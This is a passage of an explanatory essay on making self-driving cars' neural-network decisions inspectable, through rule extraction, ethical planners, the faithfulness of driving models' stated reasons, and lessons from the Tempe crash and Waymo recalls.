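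Even a perfect extraction method faces a philosophical objection. Moral particularists deny that right and wrong depend on principles. A defender of principles can account for self-defence by amending "killing is wrong" to "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Particularists hold that the features of the case determine whether the killing is wrong, even when the amended principle gives the same verdict, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains. According to Guarini, the particularist Jonathan Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without moral rules. If no finite set of principles captures good judgement, it seems that no set of rules could faithfully describe a network that had learned it.

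That conclusion is too strong. A network in a car is finite, and Chang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network choosing among a few actions always has an exactly equivalent decision tree. If particularists are right, both the network and the tree would fall short of perfect judgement, but the tree would still describe the network. Particularism does threaten short rule sets. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. An investigator cannot use a list of exceptions that is too long or complex to survey, even if it is finite and correct.

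The essay *Rules* adds that any living creature would need too many rules to pick out the relevant ones and apply them in real time. This is less of a problem for a computer, but people would still have to read the rules afterwards.

The survey results suggest that short rules can be nearly as accurate as a neural network. The readable model, with 22 parameters, was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the network. A particularist could reply that the Moral Machine had already removed most of the context by reducing each dilemma to a few characters and a traffic signal. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well such rules would work in real situations, where a pedestrian may be fleeing an attacker or directing traffic around an earlier crash.

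A better answer to the particularist is that accountability needs rules only for the cases that matter, not a description of the whole network. To find out whether the hypothetical car favours its occupant, an inspector can propose the rule "if q is greater than p, the network does not swerve". A solver could try to prove it, and for the network with w = 2 it would find a counterexample such as p = 0.2 and q = 0.3. The rule leaves many cases open, but testing it answers the inspector's question. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think of the question first, so a network could pass this test and still treat cyclists worse than pedestrians.

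### Planners with written ethics

Some engineers avoid the problem by writing the ethical part of the software themselves. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents one such planner, which is open source. Such planners estimate the risk that each possible path poses to each road user and combine the risks in a formula that anyone can read.

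*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) shows what such a formula can contain. Its "ethical" mode adds the average risk to everyone involved and a penalty for unequal risks, while its "selfish" mode counts only the risk to the car itself. Suppose path A carries a risk of 1% for the occupant and 5% for a cyclist, and path B carries 4% for each. In selfish mode, the car takes path A. Path A also has the lower average risk, at 3% against 4%. But if the penalty is half the difference between the two risks, the total is 3 + 2 = 5 for A and 4 + 0 = 4 for B, so in ethical mode the car takes path B. An inspector who only watched the car take path A could not tell whether it was selfish or was minimising the average risk, but could tell by reading the formula.

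However, this system uses the formula to train a driving policy. The formula describes the behaviour that training rewarded, but the policy may behave differently, so an inspector would still have to check the policy itself.

A planner that applies its formula directly can still depend on a neural network for its predictions. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on Geisslinger and colleagues' planner and uses such a network to predict where other road users will go. If the network consistently overestimated the danger to the occupant, the planner would favour the occupant even with equal weights in its formula. The network's estimates may therefore need explaining even when the formula's weights are visible.

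The choice of risks also matters. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises recent planners for assessing risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective, and presents one that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. The risks generally differed between perspectives. For example, other road users may find the car's next move hard to predict, and the new planner drives more cautiously in such situations.

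Ethical goal functions, which Reed and colleagues proposed for automated vehicles in 2021, also put the ethics in writing. Society would agree on what vehicles should aim for, and engineers would express this as a function for the software to maximise. Gros and colleagues have since developed the idea as "augmented utilitarianism", in which the function's score can depend on the action and the people involved as well as the outcome. Another option is to build on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts and drivers already know this standard, but engineers would have to define "reasonable" numerically.

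A published formula for crash severity can still lead to bad decisions. Goodall pointed out that if severity meant repair and insurance costs, a car would steer towards the cheaper of two vehicles. A car that minimised injuries would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which would punish people for protecting themselves. But when the formula is written down, people can notice such effects and object before a crash.

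Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that machines do not make ethical decisions, because they do not understand values such as dignity. They compare an automated vehicle to a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but its behaviour is discriminatory, so its designers must limit what it can do. Under their approach, Ethical Valence Theory, each road user has a claim to safety. Experts decide in advance which features affect the strength of a claim, and written decision rules settle conflicts between claims. An investigator could read these rules without extracting them from a network.

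### Disputes over surveys and dilemmas

People also disagree about whether anyone should build a network like Goodall's. One objection is that surveys record what people prefer, not what is right. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), one of the Moral Machine's creators described its original purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and two colleagues helped propose the voting system. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) likewise distinguishes a decision that people find credible from an ethical one. Hubert Etienne has also objected to learning vehicle ethics from surveys.

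*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows that averaging people's preferences can also let the majority decide every dilemma. Suppose 60% of voters would always save the passengers and 40% would always save the pedestrians, and both groups feel equally strongly. The average weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of the passengers, so the car always saves the passengers, although saving the pedestrians in 40% of dilemmas would match the minority's share of the vote.

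Goodall had anticipated part of the objection, warning that a network might copy what people do instead of what they believe is right. For example, a driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself. Goodall therefore proposed that people score the training cases without time pressure. But the Moral Machine's visitors had no time limit either, and their answers still disfavoured criminals and homeless people. Rule extraction cannot make such preferences right, but it could reveal them before the network is installed in a car.

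Another objection is that crash dilemmas are the wrong focus. The Moral Machine shows its visitors exactly who will die, whereas a real car has only uncertain estimates and cannot detect whether a pedestrian is a doctor. Such dilemmas are also rare. Evans and colleagues hold that a vehicle can respect everyone's claim to safety in normal driving, and that these claims conflict only in abnormal situations such as an unavoidable collision. By contrast, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* stresses that automated vehicles' actions can shift risk from one road user to another, which does not require a dilemma.

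The same weight w that decides the hypothetical crash also affects how much room the car leaves when overtaking a cyclist. Suppose that moving ten centimetres further away lowers the cyclist's risk of death by three in a billion but raises the occupant's by two in a billion, because the car is closer to oncoming traffic. If both lives count equally, the car moves over, since 3 is more than 2, but if the occupant's life counts double, it does not, since 3 is less than 2 × 2.

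If ordinary driving reveals the weight a network gives each person, rule extraction becomes much easier to test, because a fleet overtakes far more cyclists in a month than it faces unavoidable crashes in years. However, the network might weigh the same two people differently in an emergency, so an inspector would still have to test the extracted rule in simulated crashes.

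## Experiments with people and with cars that explain themselves

An inspector who extracts a rule about how a car weighs its occupant's life against a cyclist's must still understand the rule correctly. The usual measures of a rule set, fidelity and the number of rules, don't test whether people understand it, and Stan and colleagues found few user studies in the research they reviewed. An explanation can help people understand how a system decides or predict what it will do next. It can also merely persuade them to accept the system's decisions, which is harmful when a decision is wrong.

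### How well people use rules

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve using four kinds of model: decision tables, decision trees, axis-parallel rules and oblique rules. They recorded how often the answers were right, how long people took and how confident they felt. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants also found them the easiest to use.

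A decision table lists the possible combinations of conditions. For the three-neuron braking network it would look like this:

| Pedestrian ahead? | Gap closing fast? | Next lane free? | Brake hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | any | any | no |
| yes | yes | any | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no |

Exactly one row of a table applies to any situation, whereas a reader of the two extracted rules has to check both and remember the default. A program can convert a small rule set into a table without changing its content, so the table is as faithful to the network as the rules are. Oblique rules also performed worse than tables, so the shorter rule sets that oblique conditions make possible may not be easier to use.

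In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to work with rule sets about invented topics, such as an alien's food preferences, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict what the rules would recommend, check whether a given recommendation followed from them, or decide whether a change to the input would change the recommendation. Longer rule sets slowed people down, but new terms slowed them down more. In a car, for example, a rule set might define "danger" as "a pedestrian is ahead and the gap is closing fast", then mention only "danger" in the rules that follow.

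This is awkward for methods such as xDNN(ASP), whose rules include a network's hidden neurons, because every neuron threshold is a new term without a helpful name.

Understanding a rule does not guarantee better decisions. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested a system that advises people with diabetes on their insulin. Participants saw either the rule behind each piece of advice, similar past cases, or no explanation. Rules slightly improved understanding of the system. Neither kind of explanation helped people perform the task better, and both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest this happened because each explanation covered a single decision and left out the underlying reasons. A crash investigator with one rule about one crash might likewise accept a faulty decision because the rule sounds sensible.

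### Concepts on a car's display

A better test for vehicles is whether explanations help people predict what a real car will do. Motional, a robotaxi company, ran such a test with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) presented a system called CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the study in September 2026.

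The car's planner is a neural network that condenses the sensor data into an internal summary and then turns the summary into a path. CW-Net sits between these two stages and translates the summary into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", displaying each with a percentage. The planner's last stage must use these concepts to choose the path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data consisted of 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

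*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two of the road tests. In one, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. But the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In the other test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display suggested that it had not, and the driver became more careful. MIT News reports that the planner had in fact chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that the car stopped only because a separate emergency system braked.

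Larger online studies tested non-experts on real driving situations from Las Vegas. According to MIT News, the explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do. Unlike the insulin study, this is evidence of correct prediction, not only of understanding or persuasion. However, Motional used an experimental planner with notable gaps. Explanations probably help most with a system like this that makes frequent, odd mistakes, and may help less with a production car that rarely surprises people.

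Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful", because the planner acts only on the displayed concepts, and contrasts them with natural-language explanations, which may be inaccurate. This faithfulness is an advantage, but the concepts' names can still mislead. A concept may respond to something other than its name suggests, like the "pedestrian" neuron that responded to zebra crossings. Its percentage may also carry extra information, as Stan and colleagues warn about concept bottlenecks. Other errors on the display are useful to an engineer because the planner acts on them, as it did on the imaginary vehicle.

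In the cyclist test, the concepts explained the planner's choice of path, but the emergency system stopped the car. An investigator who asked why the car had braked would have found the answer in that system's records, not on the display. An explanation drawn from one network, whether in concepts, rules or sentences, cannot account for what the car does when other software overrides that network.

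CW-Net does not produce rules. The display can show that "close to cyclist" was at 80% when the car slowed down, but not whether the car would also have slowed down at 40%. The last stage of the planner would still be a promising place to extract rules, because its inputs already have names. The rules would describe the planner with CW-Net installed, which differs slightly from the original. Tomov puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%.

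### How a driving model learns to state reasons

Goodall wanted explanations in natural language, and some driving models now produce them without any extraction step. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs both text and a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes the training of one in detail:

1. The developers start with a model that can already answer questions about images and the physical world.
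2. They train it on recorded driving to predict the car's path over about the next six seconds, as a series of accelerations and curvatures. The full collection holds 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries.
3. They add reasons to 700,000 video segments. A labeller first sees only the two seconds before a decision and marks whatever might have influenced it, such as a pedestrian or a red light. The labeller then sees the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a short text that links the decision to its causes. The language model GPT-5 did most of this labelling, and people supplied or checked roughly a tenth.
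4. They train the model to produce the text first and then the path.
5. They use reinforcement learning to reward good reasons, paths that match the reasons, and safe, smooth paths.

Showing the labeller the past before the future prevents a common fault in older datasets, where the text explains a decision by something that had not happened yet. But the labeller is still an observer who does not know why the recorded driver slowed down, and the labelled explanations are not based on the network's own calculations. The model therefore learns to write what an observer would consider a good reason for the manoeuvre.

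*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a second network, the action expert, turns random noise into a path using everything the main model has stored about the images, the car's recent motion and the generated text. The text can therefore influence the path, but the action expert can also use the image information directly.

Training with reasons improved the driving. In difficult situations, the best of six paths predicted by a model trained on paths alone was on average 0.994 metres from the recorded path. Adding simple descriptions of the car's actions, without causes, reduced this to 0.928 metres, and full reasons reduced it to 0.868 metres, so about half of the gain came from naming the actions. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model trained with reasons left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the model trained without them. NVIDIA also reports 25%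 fewer close encounters with other road users, but this is a fall from 4% to 3%, with margins of ±3 and ±2 percentage points, so it may be due to chance.

The experiments with rewards are more informative about explanations. They used a small, half-billion-parameter version of the model. Another AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labeller's text, and a program checked whether the path matched the behaviour described.

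| Training | Grade for reasons | Match between reason and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasons, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the developers rewarded the model only for its reasons, the text improved but matched the car's path less well, so a regulator who judged the model by its text alone would have approved of the change.

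The reward for matching solved that problem, but it does not test the reason given after "because". The program converts the path into basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and compares them only with the action in the text. If the car slows down for a red light and the text is "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing", the action matches perfectly even though the reason is false. The reward for reasons would lower the grade if the labeller had written about the light, but it again compares the text with an observer's opinion, not with what the network used.

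These models are fast enough to run in a car. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on city streets, and it needed 99 milliseconds per decision. *GridDriver* (2026) presents a German model that outputs a path, driving indicators and an explanation. The model ran in real time on a research vehicle but did not control it. Changing the language inputs influenced the model's planning, but the researchers found problems with consistency and with linking the text to the camera images.

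### Changing the reason and watching the path

If a model's stated reason is the real one, changing it should change the path the model plans. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models. They edited the text that a model had generated for a scene, fed it back, and had the model compute the path again from the same images. One edit deleted the text, and another changed the decision, for instance from "nudge right" to "nudge left". Because any new wording can shift the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

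The table gives the average shift along the whole path. The results for ORION come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.5 cm | 64 cm | 328 cm |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 22 cm | 48 cm | 324 cm |
| AutoVLA | 67 cm | 26 cm | 258 cm |
| ORION | 18 cm | −2 cm | 241 cm |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Changing ORION's stated decision moved the path no more than rewording that decision did. This may be partly because ORION's planner uses an internal signal from the language model rather than the finished text.

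Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to every change of meaning, but deleting its text had little more effect than paraphrasing it. The model apparently drives much the same without a reason, although a false one can mislead it. This is consistent with NVIDIA's finding that reasons improve driving, because learning to write them may teach the model to notice the right things even if its path does not later depend on the text. Song and colleagues, cited by Manalu and colleagues, trained driving models with and without written reasoning. They found that planning could remain strong without it and concluded that the reasoning was a by-product.

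Manalu and colleagues call the link between reason and path weak because even the most influential change to the text's meaning had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison. The same change to the text moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane, so a wrong word could matter a great deal on the road.

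A weak link between the text and the car's path can even be desirable. If the text is "the path is clear" and the cameras show a child in the road, the car should ignore the text. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) makes this point about Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which do not follow their reasoning, but "arguably rightfully so". For eight of the ten models in that study, the fault lay in the path, not the reasoning. Some continued the car's past path into the future. Making the path depend more on the text makes the text a better explanation, but also increases the damage an error in the text can do.

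### Agreement without influence

Manalu and colleagues also left the text unedited and checked whether the car went in the direction the text described. They used only scenes in which the text specified left or right, and compared that direction with the side on which the path ended.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 66 of 74 | 89% |
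| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo results are no better than chance, and the extra reinforcement learning in Alpamayo-1.5 did not help. However, the test may be unfair to these models because it uses the end point of the path, and their texts often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its lane. If the road bends left, a car that nudges right still ends up on the left. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart at the median, which suggests that many of its statements described turns, and the end point is a much better check for those. A fairer test would measure the path relative to the lane.

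In the two experiments, AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. This is probably because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. Agreement, which NVIDIA's reward measures, is therefore poor evidence that a stated reason is the real one.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) came to the same conclusion about ORION. ORION's path matched the text in 96.5% of cases when the text called for acceleration and in 85.7% when it called for slowing down, but the study attributes the match to correlation, not causation. ORION also answers three questions about each scene, and its answers contradicted each other in 14.3% of the 126 cases the researchers read. Alpamayo's rate was below 0.2%.

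A stated reason can be true even when it does not match the car's path. In the same study, agreement between Alpamayo-R1's text and path fell to 40% when a crossing pedestrian was close. The model had begun to brake a few seconds early, so the car was already crawling while the text still called for slowing down. An investigator who compared text and path at that moment would see a contradiction, even though the car had done what the text recommended.

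### Changing the scene and watching the reason

The opposite test changes the camera images. For three of the models, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object that the text gave as the reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They then let the model generate both a new text and a new path. The new text never treated the removed object as still present.

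This is encouraging because it shows that the models do not mention the object by default. But it is a weak test, since any model that detects objects well would stop mentioning a truck that is no longer there. The path did not always change to match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

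In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data. The path changed 5.3 times as much when the stated reason also changed as when it did not. They see this as a case for using stated reasons in run-time monitoring. The result does not show that the reason controls the path, because a severe disturbance would tend to change both.

A model also has to identify which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in real street scenes into three groups. At a junction, for example, a green light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter only if they stepped out, and a car parked on the far side is irrelevant. Models then had to answer 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly. Four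 scored below chance, which is about 46% for this mix of yes/no and four-option questions.

Ten of the models were specialised for driving. Training for driving had made models 2 to 34 percentage points worse at these questions than the general-purpose models they came from. How well a model answered also did not correlate significantly with how accurately it predicted paths for the changed scenes. Many predicted paths stayed the same as in the original scene, and others changed too much.

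These scores compare a model's answers with what should make a car stop or go at that junction, so they do not directly measure whether its explanations match the real reasons for its actions. If a model braked for the irrelevant parked car and gave that as the reason, its answer would be scored as wrong, even though the explanation would be faithful and exactly what Goodall's engineer needed.

### Sentences compared with rules

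A rule such as "If a pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead, the network brakes" covers a whole region of inputs, and for a small network a solver may be able to check whether it is true. An explanation such as "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing" covers a single moment. Researchers can test it by editing that scene, but the result may not apply to the next pedestrian.

An inspector can still use a sentence to find a rule to test. From the example above, an inspector might guess that the car slows down for every pedestrian who is crossing, collect 300 varied scenes with crossing pedestrians, and check the car's path in each. If the car slows down in all of them, the inspector can be 95% confident that it fails to do so in fewer than about one such scene in a hundred. This evidence comes from the paths, so it holds even if the original sentence was false. Somebody has to think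 of the right question before a solver can check it. A fleet of cars would partly solve this problem by producing millions of such sentences.

Sentences are much less likely than extracted rules to reveal a hidden preference. Suppose that a manufacturer's model has learned to count the occupant's life twice as much as a pedestrian's. An extracted rule could show the factor of two, as in the example with the weight w. The model's text would not, because training rewards text that resembles what labellers write, and no labeller watching a video would write "swerve because the pedestrian counts half". When the car swerved, the text would be "nudge right to avoid the truck", which may be true but omits the preference the inspector was looking for.

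After a crash, an engineer can treat the car's recorded explanation as a lead, much like a driver's statement. The engineer can check recordings to see whether the car did what the text described and whether the object was there, but would have to rerun the model on edited images to test whether the object caused the car's action. This test matters because people in the insulin study found explanations persuasive even when the advice was wrong.

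Explanations in sentences do have the advantage of being available for large driving models. Alpamayo-R1 works from camera images and has up to seven billion parameters, depending on the version, and no method has produced a usable rule set for a comparable model. The solver proofs about extracted rules were for far smaller networks, such as the ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons.

*Drive the Thoughts* proposes a run-time monitor that compares each text with the path and raises an alarm if they conflict. The text does not have to give the real reasons for the path. The comparison is difficult because a text such as "pass to the left of the truck" describes a position relative to the truck, while the path is a list of coordinates, so the monitor first has to work out where the truck is. The monitor would also miss any error that affects both outputs. For example, if the model overlooks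 a cyclist, the text may be "keep speed because the lane is clear", and the path will match it.

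## Crash investigations and recalls

Goodall's first argument for rule extraction was that engineers cannot stop a crash from recurring until they know its cause. Crash investigations and recalls can partly test this claim, because they record how people explained a failure, what the company changed, and sometimes whether the failure recurred.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's records from Uber. It used them to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

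Uber's software first detected and classified objects, then predicted where each would go, and then planned the car's own path. The log shows the output of the first two stages.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
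| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her sideways movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay still. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

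Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. After that second, even the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision. In such cases it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

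Investigators could explain all this without extracting rules, because Uber's engineers had designed these steps and could describe them. The classifications are harder to explain. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but this does not explain why the label kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". If a neural network produced the labels, rules extracted from it might have helped explain the switching.

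Uber changed the later stages without needing that answer. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation with a version from September 2018, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

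The replay does not show which of Uber's changes mattered most, because Uber had made several at once. A rough calculation from the log suggests that discarding the woman's earlier positions was a more serious fault than the one-second delay before braking. The car was nearly 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and under Uber's original braking limits it needed about 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction at that moment would therefore have let it stop in time. Without the one-second delay, the car would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and still hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later allowed the brakes to build up force four times as fast, which would have lowered that speed to about 23 mph.

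The NTSB found that the crash's probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than either of these. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber's system had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber left Volvo's system on when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018.

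An attentive operator or an independent braking system can prevent a second death even if nobody ever explains the classifications, so Goodall's claim is too strong if taken literally. But the fault remains, and the backup has to work every time it recurs.

### What an end-to-end model would record

If an end-to-end driving model had been in control at Tempe, its log might contain the camera images and a planned path straight ahead at 44 mph. The model might have failed to detect the woman, or detected her but predicted that she would stop. It might also have predicted the collision and given it too little weight. Any of these faults could produce the same path, but they need different repairs.

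The developers could also record the values of the model's neurons, but nobody has assigned those values a meaning, whereas Uber's engineers had defined "bicycle" and "along the next lane". Some models have extra outputs for detected objects or give spoken or written reasons. These help only to the extent that the path depends on them, and in the experiments on driving models it often depended on them very little.

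An engineer can still rerun the model on edited images, for example with the bicycle removed, but this requires the exact version of the model and all its original inputs. For a model such as Alpamayo-R1, which turns random noise into a path, the inputs include that noise. It is up to regulators to decide what makers must record.

The two designs differ only in degree. A modular system has the same problem inside each learned module, as the changing object labels in the Tempe crash show, but investigators can at least use its log to narrow the search to one stage.

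### School buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the best-documented recent failures. US manufacturers must describe each safety recall in a report to the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the causes given in Waymo's recall reports are the company's own account.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

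NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually specific cause. Waymo's software already had a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for the bus takes precedence.

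Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December Waymo said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23, some after the recall (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

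That does not mean the update made things worse, since the period after it was almost a year and the period before it only about two months. But the update did not end the behaviour. Either the repair was incomplete, or the cars' behaviour had more than one cause and Waymo had removed only one of them. The second possibility is similar to what happens with abductive explanations, which give a sufficient reason for a decision but not necessarily the only one.

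### Freeway construction zones

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Cars that run the same software can repeat a mistake many times in one night, which makes a fault both easier to notice and more dangerous.

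According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Fixing the first fault requires changing the cars' priorities, while fixing the second requires improving their perception. Waymo may know which fault affected which car, but the report does not separate them.

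Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one. The company also gave its remote staff more ways to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said none of them caused a collision or injury. Three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, a state spokesperson said in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic.

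California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson said the new incidents had followed the corrective actions taken after May, and the ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates an effective remedy. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed it. Waymo also issued a new recall, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles, and was still working on the remedy at the end of November.

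Rule extraction could have helped with one of the two stated faults. If Waymo's planning software takes named inputs such as "cones ahead" and "distance to obstacle", an extracted rule might show every situation in which the software prioritises another hazard over the cones, not only the seven recorded in May. It would not help if the car failed to recognise the cones.

### Restricting the car instead of repairing it

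In a third recall, Waymo responded before it had a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the incident but does not explain why the software did not stop the car.

On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy. A restriction like this can reduce the danger even if no one has explained the fault. Because the cars now encounter fewer floods, a lack of further incidents would be little evidence of how well the software handles them. The same applies to the pause in freeway driving.

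Neither Uber nor Waymo reported using rule extraction in any of these cases. This is weak evidence about what they do internally, since Waymo's recall reports do not describe how its engineers diagnosed the faults. Waymo left the form's cause field blank in all three reports and explained the school bus and construction faults in the defect description instead.

### Repair by retraining

A manufacturer can also fix a learned fault without explaining it. Its engineers collect recordings of similar situations, add them to the training data with the desired behaviour, and retrain the network. They then test the new version in simulation on the original failure and many variations of it, and release it if it does well. This is a serious objection to Goodall's claim, because a repair only requires the network to behave correctly, and the cause of its mistake may be spread over millions of weights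 in a way that no short rule could describe.

However, replaying a failure tests only that kind of situation, and a change that improves driving in one situation can worsen it in another. The school bus fault appeared after a change to how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. To guard against this, engineers can write rules such as "if a school bus has its stop arm out, a stopped car stays stopped" and test them on every release. They do not need to extract such a rule from the network, but simulation cannot fully establish that the software follows it. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied scenes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate in such scenes is below about one in 1,000. If a fleet met 1,000 stopped school buses a day, a rate just under that limit could still mean about one violation a day.

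Extraction might reveal rules that nobody thought to test. A rule such as "if the car is blocking a priority vehicle, it moves off" clearly conflicts with the law on school buses when a bus has its stop arm out. An engineer who read that rule before the August release might have spotted the problem before the first citation.

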